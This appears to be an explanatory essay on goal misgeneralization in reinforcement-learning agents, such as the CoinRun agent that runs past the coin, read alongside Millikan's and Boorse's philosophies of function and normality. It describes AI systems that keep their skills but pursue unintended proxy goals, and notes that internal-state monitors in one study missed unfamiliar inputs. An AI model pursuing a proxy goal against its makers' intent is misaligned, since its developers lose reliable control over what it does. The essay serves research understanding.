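# Normal conditions, typical inputs and goal misgeneralization

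## What goal misgeneralization is and what is in dispute

CoinRun is a simple two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, dodges enemies and wins by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a computer program to play it on levels where the coin always lay at the far right end, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places. The program still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

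Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. When circumstances change, the system keeps its skills but behaves as if it pursued a goal that its makers did not intend. This worries people who work on AI safety because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that stops working. People can agree on everything the CoinRun program did and still disagree about what went wrong, especially whether anything was wrong with the program.

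### Networks, reward and training

The program that plays CoinRun, called the agent, is a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes such networks as layers of connected nodes, loosely inspired by neurons, in which every connection has an adjustable strength, or weight. The agent's first layer receives the pixels of the screen as numbers. Each later layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives a probability for each move the character could make. In an image network, early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to whole objects. A component is any identifiable part of the network whose purpose one can ask about. It may be a single node (also called a unit), a circuit (some units and the connections between them), or a direction in the network's activations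 (a particular pattern of activity across many units).

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. In reinforcement learning, the method used to train the CoinRun agent, the game returns a number called the reward after each move, which is 10 for touching the coin and 0 for anything else. After a batch of play, the training program uses gradient descent: it calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would make the better-rewarded choices more probable, then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent this way for 200 million steps of play on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so many that it could not do well by memorizing a few of them.

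The CoinRun agent's reward is used only to update its weights and is never an input to the agent. The weights stay fixed once training stops, so missing the coin repeatedly after that doesn't change the agent. The reward also doesn't depend on how the agent computes its moves. Two sets of weights that bring the character to the coin equally fast get the same reward, even if one responds to the coin and the other to the wall behind it.

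### Distribution shift

The distribution of a collection of levels, pictures or sentences is how often each kind of item appears in it, if at all. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in training and the one in use. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) counts as a shift any difference in P(X, Y), the probability that input X and correct output Y occur together. That probability is the product of P(X), the probability that the input occurs, and P(Y | X), the probability that Y is the correct output for that input, so a shift can occur in either.

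If only P(X) changes, statisticians call this covariate shift. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of chairs and bicycles might be shown paintings of them. The inputs look different, but the correct labels stay the same. In other cases, the relation between inputs and outputs, P(Y | X), changes. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from search queries, and it stopped working when the relation between searching and illness changed.

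A case that Liu and colleagues discuss at length falls somewhere between these. Suppose that nearly all waterbirds in the training pictures appear against water and nearly all landbirds against land. A classifier may then learn to sort the birds by background, in which case it will mislabel a waterbird standing in a field. The label's link to the background has changed, but its link to the bird has not. Liu and colleagues treat this as a special case of a shift in the inputs, since the right label for any given picture stays the same and only the mix of pictures differs.

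The moved coin fits the same pattern. If the input is the whole screen, only P(X) has changed. Training had no levels with a coin halfway along, but the rule is still to touch the coin. If the input is just the position of the end wall, the link between input and reward has changed, because going to the wall used to bring reward and now mostly doesn't. So it is hard to say whether the agent met a new rule or the old rule with unfamiliar inputs without first specifying what counts as the input.

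### Two ways to fail

An agent may stop doing anything sensible after a shift, which is called capability failure. Langosco and colleagues illustrate it in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives. They count an episode as a capability failure if the character dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and as goal misgeneralization if the character misses the coin but reaches the end.

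*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its surroundings and a skewed estimate of what is valuable. Improving its model of the surroundings could make the agent behave worse, because it would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a way of telling "agents" from "devices". Take the path τ that a system traces through a test level. One can calculate how probable that path would be if the system were heading for some goal or other:

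p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

The sum is over all candidate reward functions R, and η(R) is the prior probability of each. Similarly, p_dev(τ) is the probability of the same path if the system were a device, meaning a fixed rule for turning observations into moves, with no goal. A system undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new setting is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). The researchers tested this definition on paths they had constructed in a small grid. Paths that reliably led to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent's. Paths that followed a memorized route and wandered at random elsewhere had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is unmanageable in anything as large as a video game, so for CoinRun and the other games the researchers inferred a plausible goal from the behaviour.

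Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to all learning systems and added the condition that the system must still be capable, in the new setting, of the task its makers intended. They provisionally define "capable" to mean that a little further tuning would get the system to perform the task well. This condition excludes an agent that has lost the ability to reach the coin and happens to do something else well.

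Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally. Shah and colleagues say this explicitly, and Langosco and colleagues write of what the agent "appears to optimize". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) accordingly held that the examples up to then had conclusively shown goal misgeneralization only in behaviour. This matters for any argument about what the parts of the network are for, because behaviour alone doesn't show which parts produced it.

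Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen reward, which gives a system a high score for misbehaving. When the CoinRun agent misbehaved, it scored badly under the same reward it was trained on.

### The experiments of Langosco and colleagues

The CoinRun agent seemed to pursue a proxy goal, running to the right, which leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. To test how persistent this proxy was, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. In these distinguishing levels, the agent gets less reward if it runs to the end. Including just 2% of them greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

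An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so they also measured how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin. Even the agent trained without misplaced coins picked up the visible coin somewhat more often than this baseline. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network and training algorithm and found nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or not. The coin may have slightly influenced the first agent but not the second. Shah and colleagues also found that scattering coins over the last 20% of the level in training was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the level at test.

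The agent's network has two outputs on top of shared layers. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current screen. Training strengthens the actor's choices that turn out better than the critic's estimate. To investigate what the agent had learned to do, Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

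They then made the end wall passable. If the actor had been heading for the spot the critic rated highest, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The actor's proxy was therefore something like "move right" and the critic's something like "be at the wall". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the popular version, in which the agent went to the coin's original location. That description fits the critic better than the actor, which ran past that spot. The result also makes it awkward to speak of *the* goal of this agent, since one training run left two components of the same network with different proxies.

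The remaining experiments vary the kind of proxy. In one maze game, the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random inside a region around that corner, and gradually enlarged the region. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner by then predicted the cheese's position only imperfectly. A few exceptions to a proxy therefore do not always stop an agent from relying on it, although in CoinRun exceptions in 2% of training levels largely corrected the behavior.

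In the other maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, and at test it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the trainers wanted. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization *if* the agent was supposed to collect lines. The training levels don't show whether it was, because the goal in them was always a yellow line.

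Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some of them on one object and then another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair in mazes that contained both. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did, so networks may not favour colour in general. The choices were also orderly enough that a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted, for about 90% of held-out pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. An agent's whole training history, not just the last stage, can therefore affect what it does in a new setting.

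In the last of the games, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest brings reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them, and occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the corner of the screen. The proxy in this game, collecting keys, had been a means to the intended goal during training, whereas reaching the end wall in CoinRun never was.

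Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not later. These conditions aren't sufficient, because the agent might still learn the intended goal. They expect it to learn the proxy instead when the proxy is easier for the network to learn or gives more frequent positive feedback than the intended goal. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced creatures that care about food and love. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that goal misgeneralization is possible in general. Suppose two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training situation, but in some other situation whatever is best for one is very bad for the other. A training process that may return any robustly capable agent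 that does best in training can then return one that pursues the wrong goal.

### An agent that follows a bad guide

The agents above failed in settings that researchers had built to make them fail. One of the examples that Shah and colleagues report occurred in an agent that another team had trained for a different purpose. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The agent was also trained to predict the partner's position, but it received no reward for following.

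At test time, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent still steered well, but it followed the anti-expert, lost reward at nearly every stop, and scored far worse than random movement would have. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The same trained network can therefore show either goal misgeneralization or capability failure, depending on what the experimenter changes.

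This agent also differs from the CoinRun agent in that it receives its past rewards as input, so it had evidence at every step that it was on the wrong course. Ideally it would have followed the partner to the first wrong sphere, registered the loss and begun to explore. This makes it harder to blame the failure entirely on the environment than it is with an agent that has no access to its score.

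Sometimes an agent causes the shift itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes in a grid with apples, monsters and shields. Apples increased its reward and monsters reduced it. Shields gave no reward directly, but a shielded agent destroyed any monster that ran into it. Monsters were nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields helped the agent get more reward. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

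Goal misgeneralization can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating sums with two unknowns. In each example, the computer prompts for the missing values before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher generated a question asking what 6 was.

### Three descriptions of the failure

The experiments establish what these agents did and, to a fair extent, which changes in training would have prevented it, but they do not settle how to describe the failure.

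- **A sound agent in abnormal conditions.** On a reading built from the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of function, the agent's components were in order and did what they had done in training, but the conditions that explain their past success, which she calls Normal conditions, were missing.
- **A statistical deviation.** On this reading the abnormality is a matter of frequency, and lies either in an input that was rare or absent in training, such as a coin halfway along the level, or in an unusual response to it.
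- **A badly made agent.** On this reading training was supposed to produce an agent that collects coins and produced one that runs to the right, so that the defect was already there in the levels where the agent succeeded.

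## Millikan's account of Normal conditions

Calling the CoinRun agent sound but badly placed requires a standard for what its parts are supposed to do and in what circumstances. Millikan developed such a standard in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She wanted a single notion of function that applied to hearts, tools, animal signals, customs and sentences, even those that cannot perform their function.

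### Copying and proper function

A can opener too broken to open a can is still a can opener. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that the present state of such things doesn't determine their function. Their abilities don't determine it, since they lack the relevant one. Their resemblance to things that work doesn't either, because a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one. Millikan defines function by ancestry, which a diseased heart shares with healthy hearts.

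Ancestry here means a history of copying, which Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, calls the central insight of Millikan's approach. According to *Meaning naturalised* (2019), a course handout on her book, a copy must share properties with its original, a law and not chance must explain why they share them, and the original must be a cause of the copy's having them. Two identical spoons from one production line are both copies of the prototype, but they are not copies of each other because neither affected the other. Millikan calls a group of things related in such ways a reproductively established family. Hearts form one because the genes that build them are copies of earlier genes.

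Millikan's rough 1989 definition has two clauses. An item must meet one or the other to have a proper function, and she says that meeting one is close to sufficient. Under the first, an item A has F as a proper function if A is a copy of earlier items that performed F partly because of the properties A copied from them, and if A exists because they performed F. The second gives "derived" functions to things produced by a device with its own function, such as a particular dance by a particular bee.

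Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, points out that so simple a statement also fits each stage of any process that goes round in a circle. Clouds produce rain, rain fills the lakes, and water from the lakes forms new clouds, but clouds are not *for* making rain. To exclude such cases she requires a contrast with competitors. Her conditions then come to this:

1. Some ancestors of the item had the effect F.
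2. Among those ancestors and others that lacked their distinguishing trait, the trait went together with F, because it helped to cause F.
3. That correlation helps to explain why the lineage survived, and so why the item exists.

Clouds fail the test. There were never rival clouds that made no rain and died out for that reason.

The same contrast separates what an item is for from whatever else it reliably does. Millikan (1990) notes in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that making a sound is not a function of the heart, though hearts do this as regularly as they pump blood. The sound did not help animals leave more offspring. Counting how often hearts produce each effect would not show which one is their function.

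An item usually has several proper functions, each serving the next. A heart pumps blood, which supplies the organs with oxygen and nutrients so that they can do their own work. Pumping is a proximal function of the heart, and supplying the organs is a more distal one. Millikan thinks a biological device never has just one function that counts as *the* proper function, so "what is it for?" may have several correct answers.

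Millikan chose the word "proper" for its Latin root *proprius*, one's own, and not to express approval. A proper function is a norm only in the sense that an item can depart from it. Her definition also isn't meant to analyze what people have in mind when they talk about functions. William Harvey described the function of the heart without knowing anything about natural selection, but that would be an objection only if she were reporting what speakers think. She compares her definition with the statement that water is H2O. It identifies what usually underlies the things people call functions, and one should judge it by how useful it is in building theories. Many people resist some of its consequences, for example that the heart of an exact double of you, assembled by chance, would have no function. Matthen notes that philosophers still disagree over whether functions depend on history.

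### Normal explanations and Normal conditions

An item can perform its function in more than one way. What Millikan calls a Normal explanation describes how the item's ancestors performed that function in most of the cases where they succeeded. It explains how the ancestors' structure and workings, together with the circumstances they relied on, produced the effect.

Millikan's favourite illustration is the honeybee dance. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of its movement, relative to gravity or to the hive, corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the hive and the sun. The watching bees fly off in the direction the dance indicates. *A Bet With Peacocke* lists ways they might find nectar even if the dance was wrong. They might come across some on the way, a strong east wind might push them off course to a patch further west, or a beekeeper might trap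 them at the indicated spot and carry them to a good site. Each of these successes has a different explanation, but most past successes share one, which begins with the fact that there was nectar where the dance indicated.

Those dances may all have differed, so the explanation has to describe a relation between dance and nectar. Roloff explains in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that the bees' dance-producing mechanism has the relational function of producing a dance that corresponds to wherever the nectar is. On a given day, this might mean producing a dance for nectar in the southeast, at an exact angle that perhaps no bee has danced before. Millikan makes the same point with identical twins. One plays the violin and has calluses on the fingertips of the left hand, and the other plays the clarinet and has a callus on the right thumb. The calluses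 have different functions when described by location, but when described relationally they share a Normal explanation and the function of protecting the tissue underneath from whatever keeps rubbing there.

Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford's *Introduction* (2013) to a collection of essays on Millikan characterizes Normal conditions as, roughly, those that one must mention in a minimal, general explanation of how an item has managed to do its job in the past. A general explanation leaves out the east wind and the beekeeper, which would figure only in an account of one lucky flight, and a minimal one also leaves out details that make no difference to how the item did its job.

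Even a minimal explanation may include many conditions. Millikan says that for a bee dance to help bees survive, there must be nectar at the place that corresponds to the dance, the weather must be moderate, the air must be reasonably pure and the sun must not be in eclipse. There must be no traps or bee-eating animals on the direct route. The hive must contain other workers, and many parts of their bodies must be in order. Many dances achieve nothing because one of these conditions is missing.

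The nectar's location differs from the other conditions on this list because the dance varies with it, which is why Millikan says the dance represents the location and not the weather. Ryder and colleagues give the parallel case of a beaver that slaps its tail on the water to warn the colony. The other beavers need oxygen to flee, so adequate oxygen is a Normal condition for the warning to succeed, just as danger is. But beavers slap their tails when and where there is danger, and oxygen doesn't affect the timing. Normal conditions therefore include both the things an item responds to and background conditions to which it may not respond.

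In a footnote to *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan says she capitalized "Normal" in her 1984 book "to remind that these norms are ideals rather than averages". In later essays she often uses a small n for the same technical sense, which makes them easy to misread.

### Rare but Normal

The tail of a sperm is for propelling it to an ovum. Very few sperm get there, and most never come anywhere near one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 1,000,000 sperm 1,000 come within reach of an ovum, and that 10 of these fertilize one. Write C for having an ovum within reach and S for success. Then:

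P(C) = 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

P(C | S) = 10 / 10 = 1

The condition holds for one sperm in a thousand and for every sperm that succeeds. Bayes' rule connects the two figures:

P(C | S) = P(S | C) · P(C) / P(S) = 0.01 × 0.001 / 0.00001 = 1

If ova were ten times scarcer, P(C) and P(S) would both fall to a tenth of their values, and P(C | S) would still be 1. Any explanation of how a sperm fertilized an ovum must mention that there was an ovum within reach, so the presence of a reachable ovum is a Normal condition for the tail's function. In the example, 99.9% of sperm are therefore in abnormal conditions. A Normal condition also doesn't have to make success likely, since only one in a hundred of the sperm with an ovum within reach succeeds.

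A trait may rarely perform its function, just as the Normal conditions for it may rarely occur. Millikan mentions a rumour that human babies go into instant hibernation when submerged in very cold water. If they do, the response can have saved only a few babies. She holds that it still has a biological function, provided it saved enough of them to fix the relevant genes in the population. In *Biofunctions* she adds that the selection may have taken place in some wider group of animals to which humans belong, and that it is reasonable to say simply that the response has a function it seldom performs. Icy water would then be a Normal condition for the response, though hardly any baby ever encounters it. But if the response arose only as a by-product of something else, it has no function, even if it happens to save a child tomorrow. Whether the response has a function depends on its history,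 so observing babies now would not settle the question.

A common event can also fail to be Normal. Bigger fish eat most little fish. Millikan says that being eaten is the average thing that happens to a little fish, but that it is not biologically normal relative to the little fish. A biologist who studies how little fish live wants to know how they avoid being eaten, since only the ones that did so left descendants. Whether a situation is Normal depends on the item and on which of its functions is being considered. For the bigger fish's hunting behaviour, a little fish within reach is presumably a Normal condition. Similarly, being underwater is Normal for the behaviour of sharks but not for that of mice.

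Millikan mentions traits that become less useful as more members of a population have them, so that they persist only in balance with their alternatives. She suggests that perhaps such a trait should be said to have a proper function only when it is sparsely distributed. If every member had the trait, having it would be as statistically ordinary as possible, but the trait could not do its job.

Millikan gives several reasons why failure is so common in nature. Many devices get further chances. An animal whose mating display attracts nobody can display again, and a predator typically fails many times for each catch. Other devices have backups. A person who is too hot sweats, but also becomes lethargic and looks for shade. Failure is especially likely when a function depends on behaviour, because success then depends on the animal's surroundings, which it controls much less well than the inside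 of its body. She applies this to thinking as well. False beliefs are frequent and could even be average, but that would not make them Normal, because a function of the systems that form beliefs is to form true ones.

### A majority of past successes

Frequency still plays a part in the theory, because a Normal explanation has to cover the *bulk* of the past cases in which the ancestors succeeded. The count leaves out failures, however many there are.

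Suppose that 1,000 past bee flights found nectar after a dance, 950 of them at the place the dance indicated and 50 by luck. Nectar at the indicated place was then a condition of 95% of the successes, and it still would be if another half a million flights had found nothing. Because 50 flights succeeded without it, the example also shows that a Normal condition need not have been present in every success, although the ovum was present in every success of a sperm. Millikan says that such accidents don't become relevant just because some of the bees' ancestors benefited from them.

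Millikan deliberately leaves open how large the bulk has to be. She argues that natural boundaries are seldom clean and that definitions with sharper edges than nature's are of little use. For instance, when a trait has several good effects, she declines to say how small a contribution to fitness would still make one of them a proper function. Her theory also leaves some doubt about which period of a trait's history counts. She suggests that if a trait now serves a different function from its original one, selection has probably favoured it more recently for the new function. She has since accepted the objection that a trait can persist for other reasons, and finds it sensible to count only effects that a trait was selected for and still sometimes has. These gaps affect borderline cases, but no choice of threshold or period would make the absence of ova Normal for sperm.

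A condition can hold in nearly all successes without being Normal, because it may have nothing to do with them. Millikan's example is her coat. "My coat does not keep me warm because it is fur-lined and red," she writes, "nor because it is fur-lined in the winter". It keeps her warm because it is fur-lined. Even if the coat was red and the season was winter every time it kept her warm, the colour and the season are not part of the explanation, because one can leave them out and explain her warmth just as well.

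Applied to the sperm, this gives four conditions with different combinations of frequency and relevance. The figures are again invented.

| Condition | Share of all sperm | Share of successful sperm | Needed to explain success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ovum within reach | 0.001 | 1 | Yes |
| Fluid to swim in | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Being on Earth | 1 | 1 | No |
| Its being a weekday | 0.71 | 0.71 | No |

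Fluid and the planet have the same frequencies throughout, so counting can't show that only one of them is a Normal condition, and we need to know how sperm work to see the difference.

In *Biofunctions* Millikan generalizes the lesson of the coat, requiring us to describe functions and their explanations by the most general principles available. If a car leaves an asphalt road, crosses some grass and hits an embankment, it was wrecked because it left the road and hit the embankment, and the asphalt is irrelevant. The semicircular canals of the inner ear helped every human ancestor stay upright under Earth's gravity, but their function is to keep us upright in a gravitational field, not specifically one of that strength. They therefore perform the same function for an astronaut walking on the moon. A chameleon on a brown branch turns brown, but brownness is not among the Normal conditions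 for its camouflage. The explanation requires that skin and background match, and both could just as well be green.

The moon case shows that an unprecedented circumstance can still contain every Normal condition, if it differs from past circumstances only in ways that the explanation of past success did not need to mention.

The requirement rests on an assumption about which description is simpler. Someone could invent a vocabulary in which a single short word meant "fur-lined and red" and it took a long phrase to say "fur-lined". Millikan acknowledges this, but she assumes that some properties are natural and others artificially put together, and that dropping the colour is objectively a simplification. She says that defending this common-sense view of the world is not her project. The assumption is hard to doubt for fur and colour, but it matters more where people disagree about which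 properties are natural.

### Success, luck and failure

These definitions distinguish three possible outcomes for an item with a function. It may perform the function Normally, as when bees follow a dance to nectar at the place the dance indicated. It may produce the right effect by luck, as when the wind blows the bees to nectar somewhere else. Or it may not produce the effect.

Luck is a separate outcome because a good result doesn't prove that anything worked as it was supposed to. Millikan says that an animal displays a competence only when its success has a Normal explanation. If a gust of wind happens to turn a male hoverfly in the right direction to intercept a female, that is a biological accident. Accidents can also happen in thinking. Ryder and colleagues describe someone who infers from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Dan Dennett is in the next room, when by coincidence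 he is. The belief was formed in a faulty way, but the mechanisms that use the person's beliefs can use this one as well as any other true belief. A single success may therefore be lucky for one mechanism but Normal for the mechanism that uses its output.

An item malfunctions in the strict sense when it fails to perform its function because the item itself is defective. A deaf ear is malformed, but it still has the function of enabling hearing because it descends from ears that did so. An item with no defect may also fail because its surroundings lack some Normal condition. Millikan writes that such items may fail to perform properly "through no abnormality of their own". Nearly all of the unsuccessful sperm in the example fail in this way. She remarks that our own failures are frequently due to the world rather than to our inner systems.

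Millikan's account of health suggests how to tell a defect in an item from a lack of the right conditions. She describes a healthy animal as one so constructed that its parts *can* perform each of their functions adequately if the environment is appropriate. The test is therefore to imagine the same item with the missing conditions supplied. A sound sperm with no ovum nearby would then have as good a chance as its ancestors had, whereas a deaf ear would remain deaf in any surroundings in which ears have ever worked. An item may also be defective and lack the right conditions, in which case supplying them will not be enough.

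Whether something malfunctioned also depends on which item is being assessed. Suppose a dance correctly indicates nectar, but the bees that watch it have damaged wings and never arrive. The wings malfunctioned, but the dance did not, because healthy workers are among the circumstances it depends on. Anyone who attributes a failure to "the circumstances" therefore needs to specify which part's circumstances they mean, because these include the other parts of the same animal or colony.

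An item may be defective because it was produced in abnormal conditions. Millikan notes that devices that produce other things sometimes have to work in conditions that are not Normal for them, and that their products may then have the wrong structure and be unable to do what they are for. In such a case the producer was sound, but its product is defective and will remain so after conditions return to Normal.

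## The statistical account of normality

Millikan's standard disregards how common a condition is, but in ordinary speech "normal" mostly means common. In *The Meaning of Clinical Normality* (2022), the philosopher Christopher Boorse argues that, apart from technical uses in fields such as geometry and chemistry, the word always means typical, at least typical or at most typical. A Floridian who longs for normal temperatures during an August heat wave wants temperatures that are at most typical, and wouldn't object to a cool spell. Boorse thinks the word never contains a value judgment, though listeners often supply one. A purely statistical description of an agent's failure would therefore leave out what its makers wanted.

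Frequency alone is a poor test of health. Red hair is unusual but healthy, while tooth decay is a disease that nearly everyone has. Boorse therefore applies the test of frequency only to how well the parts of an organism work.

### Boorse's theory

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) bases his account of function on goals. An organism has a goal, in his sense, if it tends to adjust its behaviour to changes around it in ways that keep leading to the same result. Goals form a hierarchy. Cells manufacture compounds, which help muscles contract, which helps an animal catch prey. For physiologists, the top goals are the individual's survival and reproduction, and a part's function is what it contributes to them. The heart's function is therefore pumping rather than making a sound, since only pumping contributes to those goals. Boorse agrees with Millikan about hearts, but without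 asking how hearts came to exist.

His definitions are, in slightly shortened form:

1. The reference class is a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design, in practice an age group of one sex of a species.
2. A normal function of a part is a contribution to survival and reproduction that is statistically typical in that class.
3. An organism is healthy if every internal part is ready to perform its normal functions, with at least typical efficiency, on typical occasions.
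4. A disease is a type of internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency.

The statistical account uses frequency in three ways. First, the contribution has to be typical, which rules out lucky accidents. If a squirrel about to be run over is saved because its tail catches in a crack, defence against cars is still not a function of squirrel tails. Second, the efficiency has to be at least typical, so a long-distance runner's unusual heart is not diseased, and people don't suffer from night blindness just because cats see better in the dark. Third, the occasion has to be typical. Blood should clot after a wound and not all the time. A haemophiliac who never gets hurt is still ill, because their blood would not clot properly if they were injured.

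The theory has to be adapted before it can apply to a neural network. Reward might replace survival and reproduction, and the reference class might be all the agents that one training procedure produces from different random starting weights. An agent that runs past a coin halfway along the level could then count as perfectly healthy, if finding a coin there is not a typical occasion. An agent with a fault could also count as perfectly healthy if every agent in the reference class had the same fault.

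Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, objects that empirical facts alone can't determine health on Boorse's theory, because they don't determine which reference class to use. A heavy drinker's liver may do badly for a person of that age and sex but be quite typical of heavy drinkers. The same difficulty arises in CoinRun. Missing the coin is typical of agents that always found it at the end of the level in training, but much less typical of the whole series of agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, most of which had seen at least some coins in random places.

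### Typical inputs, internal states and outputs

The counterpart in machine learning keeps the frequencies and drops the functions. It takes the training distribution as the standard and counts something as deviant if it is improbable under that distribution. That leaves open what the "something" is, and there are three candidates:

- **The input.** p(x) is the probability of the input x, such as a screen of the game, in training.
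- **The internal state.** p(h) is the probability, over all the training inputs, of the activity h that an input produces in some layer or component.
- **The output.** p(y) is the probability of the output y in training. One can also ask how probable y was after inputs of a similar kind.

For each of these, an investigator chooses a small number ε and flags whatever has a probability below it. With computer-generated levels, nearly every screen is new, so the investigator can't use the probability of one exact screen and has to sort screens into kinds or estimate how densely the training screens cluster around a given one. Boorse similarly points out that hardly any man is of exactly average height, so what people call normal has to be a range around the average.

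A range needs limits, and Boorse admits that only convention can fix them. Medical laboratories usually measure a group of apparently healthy people and take everything within two standard deviations of the mean, or about 95% of the results. This guarantees that some healthy people fall outside. If a healthy person takes n independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a result outside the range, then

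P(at least one unusual result) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 40% for 10 tests, 64% for 20 and 99% for 100. A layer with several hundred units is rather like a laboratory with several hundred tests. If each unit had its own 5% limit, a great many perfectly ordinary screens would produce "abnormal" activity somewhere. (The units of a network are not independent, so the formula gives only a rough idea.) One can set stricter limits or score the whole pattern of activity at once, but Boorse has a further warning that still applies. Most clinical tests measure a function only indirectly. Creatinine in the blood is a waste product with no function at all, and doctors measure it for what it indicates about the kidneys. An unusual reading is at best evidence of a fault, and the evidence may be weak.

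The three probabilities can also come apart. Take a screen x from the middle of a CoinRun level, of a kind that was common in training, and add a coin to it to make a new screen x′. Training never included a coin there, so p(x′) is practically zero. But suppose that the activity in some layer is h = f(x), and that f doesn't respond to coins. Then

f(x′) = f(x)

and the strange screen produces exactly the same internal state as the familiar one. If everything the agent does depends on that layer, its next move will be the same too.

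Something close to this seems to happen in practice. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, and compared several methods of deciding when to ask. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but agents using methods based on their internal state asked only after they had already made mistakes. Further investigation found that the internal state did not appear to represent the coin at all, which fits the earlier result for the critic. The evidence comes from a single game, and some agents may represent the coin weakly, but it shows that a monitor watching for strange activity inside a network can miss a strange input.

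Whether the agent's output in CoinRun was unusual depends on how one describes it. Moving right is about the most ordinary thing this agent does, but running past a coin without touching it can hardly ever have happened in training, because the coin lay against the end wall. So the input and the outcome are deviant, but the individual moves are not, and the internal activity that leads to them may not be either. By contrast, if an agent does nothing coherent when an experimenter turns its view upside down, one would expect its input, internal activity and output all to look unusual.

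### Three advantages, and an accidental double

One attraction of the statistical standard is that anyone with the network and its training data can estimate how often something like the present input or activity occurred. Millikan's standard requires a causal explanation of past success, which may be much harder to find. Kingma has complained that the facts about a trait's evolution are mostly inaccessible. *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, a defence of theories that base function on selection, replies that the recent history of many traits is clear enough. People in northern Europe, for instance, lost much of their skin pigment because lighter skin helped them make vitamin D in weak sunlight. The statistical standard's advantage is probably smaller for networks than for animals, since engineers can keep a full record of training, but even a full record doesn't settle which of an agent's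 effects explain why training produced that agent.

A second attraction is that a part can have a function as soon as it is useful, whatever its origin. In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini define functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, much as Boorse does. They hold that when a bacterium acquires a gene for antibiotic resistance from another bacterium, the gene has its function in the new bacterium at once, before any selection there. The philosopher Fabian Hundertmark replied that the gene brings its own history of selection with it. The case is therefore less of a problem for views like Millikan's than it looks.

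The third is that the standard seems to treat identical networks alike. Two networks with the same weights compute the same thing from every input, and it is hard to see how one could be faulty and the other sound. Millikan's theory allows the two to differ. In the clearest case, she imagines scattered molecules suddenly coming together by chance beside you to form your double. On her theory, the double's heart has no function, its eyes are not for finding its way about, and its scratching of an itch has no purpose. The equivalent for a network would be a random number generator that happened to print out the CoinRun agent's weights. A copied file would not be equivalent, because a copy has ancestors.

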